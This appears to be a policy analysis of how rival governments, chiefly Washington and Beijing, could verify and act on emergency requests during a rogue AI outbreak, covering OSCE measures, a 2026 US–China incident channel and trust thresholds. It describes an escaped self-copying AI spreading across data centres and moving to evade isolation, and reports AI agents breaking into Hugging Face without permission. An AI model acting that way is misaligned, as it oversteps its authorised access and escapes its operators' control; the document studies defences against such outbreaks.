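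The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Comment by the Information and Press Department* (2016) described the new measures as a product of Russia's "active contribution" and named three elements of Russia's approach that the final text contained: the voluntary nature of the measures, the key role of states in protecting infrastructure, and the use of authorised and protected channels for sensitive information. Two years after Russia annexed Crimea, the ministry also said the agreement showed that Euro-Atlantic consensus was possible "regardless of political considerations".

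The United States also wanted voluntary measures. Tim Maurer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the Helsinki Commission that Russia had proposed a bilateral treaty with the United States in the late 1990s. Washington objected and promoted voluntary norms instead.

The two governments disagreed more about who should take part. The American statement on the 2016 decision stressed the role of companies, technical experts and civil society in governing the internet, while the Russian one stressed the role of states. In a rogue AI outbreak, an American company would have the best information, as one did after the Hugging Face attack. A Russian official who expects to hear only from a ministry might distrust a call in which an OpenAI engineer does most of the talking.

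The sovereignty language of 2013 also gives Moscow a ready reason to refuse any demand to switch off systems in Russia. But a government that claims the right to control its national networks has probably kept the means to do so, and could grant a request faster than Washington could.

### The record since 2013

Most of the documented activity has been tests and meetings. By September 2017 the OSCE secretariat had run two communication checks. In one it emailed the listed officials to see whether they would respond. In the other it asked them to consult colleagues in their governments and send a coordinated answer, which comes closer to testing the step where Norway's notice failed. The states had also tried a scenario exercise. Wray said the challenge was making sure all the contact points knew "exactly what to do" when a call about a cyber incident came.

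An email check is a poor rehearsal for an emergency in which an AI may be reading the email. These messages also came from a secretariat that both sides accept as neutral, whereas an emergency request would come from a rival.

There is no well-documented case of a state using measure 3 to hold consultations during a serious attack. The clearest use of a prearranged cyber channel between rivals came under a separate agreement that Presidents Obama and Putin made in June 2013. The agreement let each government send urgent messages about cyber incidents through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that normally exchange arms control notices. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used this channel to warn Moscow about interference in the US election. By American accounts the Russian reply was noncommittal. American officials saw no tampering with the vote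 count in the election a week later, but they could not tell whether the message had played any part in that.

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States suspended the joint commission in which the two governments discussed cyber security and other subjects. Alex Crowther of the National Defense University told the Helsinki Commission that most organisations had stopped talking to Russia after 2014 and that the OSCE was one of the few places left for talks. The second set of measures dates from this period, so the loss of other contacts didn't stop the work in Vienna and may have made it more valuable.

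The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 did more damage. The working group kept meeting, but the OSCE decides by consensus, and its members have since struggled to agree even on a budget and a chair. The OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security* still lists sixteen measures, and the latest decision it mentions is a December 2017 request by foreign ministers for the organisation to strengthen the work. All 57 states, including Russia, remain politically committed to the measures in 2026, but that doesn't show that the Russian contact point would answer an American call.

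### Hollow promises or a usable line

One argument that the measures are hollow is that Russia was attacking Ukraine's power grid while it negotiated them. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine in December 2015 and struck the grid again in Kyiv in December 2016. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with both attacks. Between the two, Russia adopted a measure on protecting critical infrastructure. Alex Tiersky, who moderated the 2017 briefing, noted that Russia had also been accused of hacking the OSCE and breaking several arms control agreements. He asked the panel how confident anyone could be that Russia would treat these measures differently.

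Crowther replied that if Russia were holding back because of the measures, outsiders might never know. That is true, but the same could be said however Russia behaved, so it does little to support the measures. His stronger argument was that at an OSCE meeting American officials can tell the Russians what they think in front of all of NATO's members and many smaller countries, so everyone hears the same thing. He also thought that Russian leaders saw their own hacking as a defence against American efforts to remove them. If so, each side needs somewhere to learn what the other believes it is doing.

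The critics are right that a government's signature on the sixteen measures reveals almost nothing about its intentions. Russia could sign and attack in the same year because the measures contain no promise of restraint. But they can still be useful for an emergency request, because even a deceitful government needs working contact points. It may want to report a real accident, and it gains nothing from leaving genuine calls unanswered in peacetime. That shared interest is enough to keep the contact list up to date.

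Naming a contact in advance may not ensure that someone answers in a crisis. The October 2016 message got through because the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers have staff on duty at all hours for other business. An official on an OSCE list may have a different main job and a telephone that nobody answers at night. The critics have a stronger point here, because a line that seems to be staffed but isn't could delay a request while the requester waits for a reply.

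### The UN's contact directory

The United Nations has built a wider version of measure 8. A UN group of government experts on cyber security failed to agree on a report in June 2017. A later working group, open to all UN members, agreed in 2023 on a global directory of contact points, which opened in May 2024. Each state can name a diplomatic contact and a technical one. More than a hundred states joined within about a year, and the UN's disarmament office runs regular tests in which contacts have to answer a message.

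In July 2025 the member states agreed to replace the working group with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which was to begin work in 2026 and maintain the directory. The directory's one clear advantage over the OSCE's arrangement is that China can take part. But it is voluntary, and it gives a requester names rather than a secure line or a procedure. Washington would be unlikely to use it to reach Beijing in an emergency, but might use it to reach the dozens of smaller countries that it has no hotline with and where copies of the AI are running.

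### The US–China incident channel

The channel that Washington and Beijing started to set up in 2026 is the one that matters for Washington's most likely request.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 September | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposes an alert system to Chinese officials in New York |
| 25–26 September | After a summit in Washington, each government announces an incident channel and a regular dialogue |
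| 2–3 November | A separate working group on military crisis communication meets in Washington |
| 10 November | Bessent says that the two countries are establishing the channel |
| 19 November | Presidents Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 27 November | Date set for the next round of the dialogue |

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators kept export controls on AI chips out of the proposal. That may explain why the proposal went further than the 2024 Geneva talks, which soon turned to those controls.

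*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, each of which describes the channel in a single sentence. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for all AI. The Chinese State Council used almost the same words but kept "AI". The difference in terms is harmless as long as both sides know they mean the same thing. Neither text defines "incident", which is a bigger problem.

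In his November speech, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models before release, according to Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he told the same audience to have no illusions about the two countries' differences. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

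Outside experts have guessed at which incidents would count. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger was an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company in July 2026, Triolo's trigger would have required an American call, while Chan's probably would not.

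A low threshold would give the operators frequent practice and build the record of accurate reports described earlier. But each report would expose a weakness in somebody's systems, and operators of a busy channel might come to treat alerts as routine, which is how Norway's notice got lost. With a high threshold, the channel might not be tested until the first real message. The two governments could choose a high threshold for alerts and also send regular test messages, as the operators of the Moscow hotline did.

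EconoTimes describes the alerts as warnings from each side about incidents involving its own models. But a victim may not know whose AI it is facing, as Hugging Face at first did not. If Washington and Beijing both saw unfamiliar agents in their networks and assumed they belonged to the other, neither would think it had to alert the other. An agreement would therefore also have to cover AI systems of unknown origin.

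The public descriptions also refer to warnings, which a government can receive without acting. To meet an emergency request, it must find, within hours, someone with the authority to close data centres.

It is also unclear who would answer an emergency request. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), in Taiwan's United Daily News, reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue, and that officials have prepared it within the two countries' trade talks. Both presidents listen to these men, which is an advantage. But treasury officials don't run networks, and Triolo expects the channel would need its own technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulators. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks incidents affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach the two leaders. An emergency request would need both routes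 at once, because engineers have to check the evidence while the leaders decide.

Tying the channel to trade is also risky because Beijing has often cut contacts to show displeasure. The two militaries have held regular talks on safety at sea under a 1998 agreement. Beijing suspended the talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then US House speaker, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In February 2023, after American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kurt Campbell, President Biden's coordinator for Asia, complained in 2021 that hotlines to Beijing had rung for hours in empty rooms.

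Moscow used its hotline with Washington in the worst crises of the Cold War, but Beijing has sometimes treated answering a call as a favour to Washington. An AI hotline would be much more useful if the two governments agreed in writing that neither would suspend it over an unrelated dispute. Chinese officials might accept that more easily for an AI hotline than for a military one, because answering wouldn't imply that American ships have a right to sail near China.

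There are some signs that relations are improving. The September summit also produced an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the working group on these communications met in early November. But Chinese officials have been careful not to overstate the importance of the AI channel. On 28 September, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether the channel reflected the American preference for a narrow warning system over China's broader approach to governing AI. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China would keep talking to Washington and that the United Nations should remain the main forum, Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports.

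The Shenzhen meeting showed how little of this is in writing. Bessent told an American broadcaster afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks mentions it. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) was already proposing in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an essay for the Chinese outlet Caixin, that the dialogue next cover what developers must do before they release a system. That is a reasonable subject, but the governments haven't yet publicly settled who would answer an emergency call.

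Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. The American nonprofit they write for, the Institute for Security and Technology, also has a project, CATALINK, that aims to build a crisis communication system that keeps working when other networks fail. Washington and Beijing would need both a habit of talking and a line that survives an outbreak.

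### Drafting the agreement before the crisis

A channel would be more useful if the two governments already had proposals to discuss on it. Chatham House, a London policy institute, recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements for AI crises, which officials draft before a crisis and keep ready. Its example is a plan to phase out HFCs, a group of gases used in refrigerators. The United States had a full draft years before governments agreed on the phase-out at Kigali in 2016, and the existing text sped up the final deal.

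The institute sets three conditions for such a draft. States have to settle its core in advance, including the main obligations, the technical terms and how they will manage compliance. It should come in separate parts, so governments can pick the ones that fit the crisis. And bodies have to be ready to carry it out and monitor it. The institute also suggests agreeing on red lines that would trigger particular procedures when an AI crosses them.

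Rivals could agree in advance on a template for emergency requests. It might specify which office signs, what format the evidence takes, how the rival asks questions, when the next call takes place, and how the requester withdraws a mistaken request. Lawyers and translators could spend a year settling the wording. In an emergency, officials would fill in the addresses and times, and the rival's staff would recognise the document.

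In an emergency, the draft would save officials time on wording, but perhaps little else. Chatham House thinks drafting is easy in calm times partly because governments can put off the hardest questions, such as enforcement, sharing the burden and limits on sovereignty. The HFC negotiators could return to such questions over months, but Beijing would have to answer them before morning, since deciding whether to close a Chinese data centre at American request is a decision about sovereignty. The draft would save more time if the two governments also tackled some of these questions in advance.

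Each government would also have to give its officials the power to carry out what the draft describes. Chatham House recommends emergency powers that take effect under defined conditions and remain subject to courts and public scrutiny. Without such powers, an American president who promised to close cloud regions under a joint plan would still have to rely on the wartime powers of 1934 or on the companies' goodwill.

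The same report suggests teams of technical experts who could respond to an AI crisis across borders, and describes allies with intelligence-sharing agreements as the most realistic members. Teams limited to those allies would help Washington coordinate with London or Tokyo, but would leave out the government whose trust is hardest to win.

### Where the gaps are

The largest gap in the OSCE measures is that they cover Russia but not China, the other rival Washington would be most likely to call. The 2017 ministerial decision invited the organisation's partner countries to join the discussion, but its Asian partners, such as Japan, South Korea and Australia, do not include China. The ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum for Asia and the Pacific that includes China, Russia and the United States, has also worked on cyber CBMs, and the UN directory covers the whole world. None of these gives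 Washington and Beijing a tested, staffed line to each other.

The measures also assume that someone is using the technology. Their stated aim is to reduce conflict that stems from the use of ICTs, and the only measure about non-state attackers, measure 6, deals with terrorists and criminals. States can consult each other about an attack, accuse a user or ask the police for help. A rogue AI has no user to accuse, and the government whose company built it may be as surprised as the victim. The sixteen measures have no category for a rogue AI, so an official who received an alert about one might well treat it as a state attack, the interpretation that Washington most needs Beijing to avoid.

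This second gap would be easier to close, because it needs new wording and some training for people who already meet several times a year. The OSCE states could agree that measure 3 covers AI systems outside anyone's control and run a communication check with a rogue AI scenario. The OSCE decides by consensus, so even that is uncertain, but a few willing states could try it without a new decision because the measures are voluntary. The US–China channel could include such systems from the start, because its rules are not yet written.

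## Combining the signals and asking for less

A tested line and an agreed form would get Washington's request to the right officials in Beijing, but they would still have to decide whether to act on it. They should comply once the chance that Washington is sincere reaches the acceptance threshold. Washington can therefore give them more reason to believe the request, or lower the threshold by asking for something that would do less damage if the request were a trick.

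### When three signals count as one

In the earlier example, Beijing gains 20 by granting a sincere request (G) and loses 80 by granting a deceptive one (L), so its threshold for granting a request is a 0.8 probability that the request is sincere. Its starting estimate is 0.3. Suppose Washington closes some of its own data centres, hands over malware samples and admits observers, with likelihood ratios of 1.5, 3 and 4 respectively. All the figures in this section are illustrative. For simplicity, deceivers are treated as one group and G stays at 20, although proof of the outbreak would raise G.

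If the three signals are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 18. That turns odds of 3 to 7 into odds of nearly 8 to 1, a probability of about 0.89. At that probability, Beijing can comply.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. If every sincere government would perform all three acts, the ratios mean that two thirds of deceivers could manage the closure, a third could produce convincing samples, and a quarter could fool the observers. If these abilities are unrelated, only one deceiver in 18 can do everything. But a government that has planned a deception for months has probably prepared for all three tests. If the quarter that can fool the observers can also do the rest, one deceiver in four passes every test. The three acts together are then no stronger evidence than the observers alone, and the probability is about 0.63.

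Beijing wouldn't know which case it faced. To reach 0.8, it would have to believe that no more than about 11 percent of deceivers could pass all three tests. If it saw even a 30 percent chance that the abilities overlap completely, it would have to refuse.

Signals can also overlap because they expose the same deceivers. The samples and the closure both work mainly against hoaxers, so once Beijing has tested the samples, it learns little more from the closure. It would learn much more from observers, who can catch a padded list.

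Patell and Guest think that no single measure would reassure a rival about American restraint, but that several layers together might, such as diplomacy, changes to AI systems and stronger oversight by Congress. Different people control these layers, so a deceiver would have to corrupt more of its own government to fake them all. An emergency request could likewise rely on cloud companies to carry out the closure, Chinese engineers to test the samples, and embassy staff to question the analysts. Beijing could also ask during the night for something nobody in Washington had expected, such as a particular company's logs.

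### Making a trick less damaging

Suppose Washington narrows the request so that China would lose 20 instead of 80 if it were a trick, and would still gain 20 if it were sincere. The threshold falls to 20/(20 + 20) = 0.5, so the probability of 0.63 that was too low before is now enough. The samples alone would also be enough, since a ratio of 3 raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.56.

Patell and Guest describe "foreclosure guarantees", steps that leave a state unable to exploit its advantage, whatever it later wants. They think these would be very hard to arrange for future AI systems, because a rival couldn't easily verify them. The rival in an emergency has an easier task, since it controls its own switches and can refuse to create the opening that a deceiver wants. Five rules would help it refuse.

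| Rule | What it denies a deceiver | What it costs an honest requester |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese staff carry out every step in China | Direct access to Chinese systems | The work may be slower, and Americans can't check it |
| No American code runs on Chinese machines | A way in, disguised as a scanner or a repair | Chinese engineers have to write their own tools |
| Military and nuclear links are exempt | The openings it would want most | The AI may hide there, where only China can look |
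| Each step lapses after a few hours unless Beijing renews it | A long outage | Copies of the AI may restart if a renewal comes late |
| Both countries act at the same minute | A one-sided loss of computing power or communications | Washington gives up systems it may need that night |

Beijing shouldn't have to say which addresses it is exempting, because that would give American planners a map of its military networks. It could report only how many machines it has dealt with.

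Dividing a large request into small ones doesn't reduce the danger by itself. If China closes ten data centres one after another and keeps them all closed, it ends up as exposed as if it had closed them together. To limit its exposure, it would have to inspect and reopen each one before closing the next, so that only one or two were ever offline.

A step that would benefit China even if Washington were lying requires no trust, because L is zero and so is the threshold. The no-regret steps in RAND's exercise, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised, are of this kind. Smith and colleagues report that the players also wanted plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles. The same steps would suit Beijing, provided that Chinese officials chose the data centres.

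Washington could therefore begin by asking China to put its network defenders on alert. A government about to attack Chinese military networks would be reluctant to ask for this, while an honest one would lose little. The request would still be weak evidence of honesty, because a deceiver might expect any alarm to put the defenders on alert anyway. Washington should also describe what it expects the AI to do next, because uncertainty about further attacks pushed players in the exercise towards more aggressive responses.

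### Osgood's arms race in reverse

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, designed a strategy for rivals who distrust each other too much to negotiate. He noticed that each great power already answered the other's military moves, and he hoped they would answer friendly moves the same way, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He called the strategy graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

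One state begins with a conciliatory step that is small and reversible enough not to endanger its own security, but large enough to convince its rival that something has changed. If the rival makes a comparable move, the first state takes a bigger step, as Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) explains. Under Osgood's rules, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), the state should announce each step publicly beforehand, invite the rival to reciprocate, and keep going for a considerable time even if the rival does not respond.

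President Kennedy's speech of 10 June 1963 is the usual example. He announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and within ten days negotiators had agreed on the Moscow hotline. A treaty banning atmospheric tests followed. By autumn the exchange had stalled, partly because West Germany and other allies objected and an election was approaching. The exchange may not have been a test of Osgood's theory, since Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said the president had planned nothing beyond the speech.

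A closer precedent for an emergency request came in 1991. That August, Soviet officials detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power, and President Bush and his advisers grew alarmed about who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove similar weapons from its ships, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He said he would do this whatever Moscow did, and invited it to take matching steps. Gorbachev announced a similar list on 5 October.

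Bush, like a government facing a rogue AI, wanted a rival to secure something dangerous that it might lose control of, and he began with cuts to his own arsenal. But he had advantages that a government making an emergency request would lack. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a major arms treaty in July, and Gorbachev had his own reasons to make cuts and could take a week to answer.

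Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, compare Bush's announcement of arms cuts with Gorbachev's 1985 pause in nuclear testing. American officials dismissed the pause partly because Gorbachev wrote to Reagan only a day before Soviet media published the news. Bush sent someone to brief Gorbachev, then telephoned him before going on television. Bidgood and Revill can't tell whether this courtesy, the warmer relationship or the size of the cuts made the difference. They advise governments to tell the rival privately first and to choose steps that are costly and hard to reverse.

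That advice seems to contradict Osgood, who wanted steps to be reversible, but in an emergency each government could follow one of the two rules. Washington's steps should be hard to undo, so that it can't close a data centre for an hour and reopen it once China has complied. Beijing should take steps that it can reverse quickly if they turn out to be a mistake. Osgood's rule about announcing steps publicly fits less well, because the AI might hear the announcements.

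Schelling's work on bargaining helps explain another weakness of small exchanges. He imagined two parties each promising a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does the same. If they give in small instalments, each can test the other at little risk. But a patient deceiver would pay every instalment until one was large enough to be worth keeping. In an article on American and Russian nuclear diplomacy, Bidgood cites Nicholas Wheeler's version of this objection, which is that Osgood's strategy doesn't ensure that a rival who was honest when the stakes were low will stay honest as they rise. Osgood later expanded his rules to better protect the first mover against betrayal.

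Beijing should therefore treat good American behaviour in the early steps as weak evidence of sincerity. It would learn more from samples, observers and its own network records. It should use the small steps mainly to limit its losses.

### A first day, hour by hour

The table shows one possible sequence. It assumes that the two governments already have a secure line with digital signatures and a template for the request, and that Beijing has posted a few engineers to its embassy in Washington. Hours are counted from the first call.

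| Hour | What Washington does | What Beijing does | What Beijing learns | Where it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calls privately, asks Beijing to raise its guard, and says which American sites will close and when | Checks the signature, and strengthens its defences | Whether the call is authentic | Here, having lost nothing |
| 1 | Sends samples, traces of infection and model fingerprints | Tests the samples and searches its own networks | Whether the software does what Washington says, and whether it is in China | It can go on searching and decline the rest |
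| 3 | Closes the named sites at the announced minute | Watches the traffic, and sends embassy staff to read a power meter | Whether Washington keeps its word | A late or partial closure is a reason to stop |
| 4 | Isolates machines in the United States that Beijing has picked from a list of suspects | Isolates Chinese machines where its own engineers have found the AI | Whether the traces lead to the right machines | It can reconnect them in minutes |
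| 8 | Lets the embassy's engineers question the analysts who compile the list | Decides whether to renew the first step | Whether someone has padded the list | It can strike out any entry the engineers doubt |
| 10 | Closes more buildings, matching the Chinese ones in size | Closes data centres where it can't separate the infected machines, a few at a time | Whether the AI is slowing down, and whether anyone is exploiting the closures | It can let each closure lapse |
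| 24 | Withdraws, renews or widens the request | Its leaders decide on the next day | Whether a day of closures has helped | It can keep the narrow steps and refuse wider ones |

With the illustrative ratios, the samples raise Beijing's confidence in the request to 0.56 soon after hour 1, which is enough for the narrow steps at hour 4, since those need 0.5. If the signals are independent, the American closure raises it to 0.66 and the observers then raise it to 0.89. If one group of deceivers can fake everything, the closure adds nothing and the observers raise it only to 0.63. The narrow steps are worth taking in both cases. Beijing would not have to judge how well prepared a deceiver might be until hour 24, and then only if Washington asked for something that needs 0.8.

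If the AI hasn't reached China, Chinese engineers could still run the samples, but they would find no infected machines to isolate at hour 4. Washington could instead ask China to block traffic from a list of infected servers in other countries. China would do this at its own border, could check that none of the addresses mattered to its forces, and could remove the block at any time.

The two governments should agree beforehand that a pause does not mean a refusal. Otherwise Washington might take a Chinese pause at hour 8 to mean that Beijing had joined the other side, just when the United States had most reason to fear that someone would exploit the emergency. A call every hour would help, even if neither side had news.

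### Whether the AI would move faster

An AI that copies itself will keep spreading while officials build trust. If the number of infected machines doubled every two hours, it would quadruple by the first Chinese isolation at hour 4 and reach about 4,000 times the original number by hour 24. Isolating data centres in sequence would also warn the AI, and copies that detected one isolation might move to a data centre that was still connected.

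A faster sequence would work only if Beijing agreed to it. If Washington asked for everything in the first minute, Beijing's estimate would be 0.3 and its threshold 0.8, so it would refuse, and the delay would be much longer than four hours. Washington could give the AI less warning by sending each list privately and having both countries close everything on it at once.

Beijing could also agree in advance to take the smallest steps before checking anything. Suppose that Chinese carriers automatically blocked up to a thousand foreign addresses for thirty minutes whenever a properly signed list arrived. If acting on a sincere list gained China 5 and acting on a deceptive one lost it 2, complying would be worthwhile when the probability of sincerity exceeded 2/7, or about 0.29, just below Beijing's starting estimate of 0.3. Its engineers could use the half hour to test the samples. A deceiver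 could abuse this system, so Beijing would need to limit the length of the list, exclude its own essential services, and stop complying after the first deceptive list.

Trust may not be the slowest part of the process, and a reporting rule that saved three days would help more than a bolder request that saved four hours. OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Australia waited 29 days to hear about the Medicare breach. Lee and Hedlin (2026) point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal rule specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 doesn't require it either. In China, several agencies share responsibility for supervising AI and would have to coordinate to judge a serious risk.

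None of this helps against an AI that does its worst damage in the first ten minutes. Neither country's leaders could meet in that time, so only defences each country had already installed would help. The sequence is for slower outbreaks, such as the one in RAND's scenario, where the agents were still spreading a week after the first attack.

### Whether a small request is worth making

A narrower request also does less to stop the AI, which the example above ignored by keeping G at 20. The threshold depends on the ratio of L to G, so narrowing helps only if the danger to China shrinks by a larger proportion than the benefit. At a probability of 0.63, Beijing can accept a possible loss of up to about 1.7 times the gain, so if L is 20, G has to be at least about 12. If the request were so narrow that G fell to 5, the threshold would be back at 0.8, and Beijing would be right to refuse.

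How quickly the benefit shrinks depends on the AI. If an outbreak spreads from a few large data centres that hold most of the copies, closing those might achieve nearly as much as closing everything. If any surviving copy can start again, partial measures only delay the spread. Removing 90 percent of the copies sets the AI back by a little over three doublings, which is less than seven hours if it doubles every two hours.

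Seven hours could still be valuable. Software makers could release a patch for the flaw the AI exploits, American analysts could find more infected machines, and Chinese engineers could finish checking the list. Beijing might learn enough to take a larger step, though it should give less weight to any trust based only on Washington's good behaviour so far.

Small steps are unlikely to lead to the most drastic measures, however well they go. Cutting undersea cables or shutting off power across whole provinces is slow to reverse and leaves China exposed all at once. An official who reasons from the worst case, and so needs to be 99 percent sure, would still refuse. He might change his mind if he saw Chinese power stations failing, because refusing would then do harm too.

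Washington should tell Beijing in the first call what it might have to ask for later. The warning could frighten Beijing into refusing the small request too. But if Washington hid the larger request until hour 24, Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect that the early steps had been bait.
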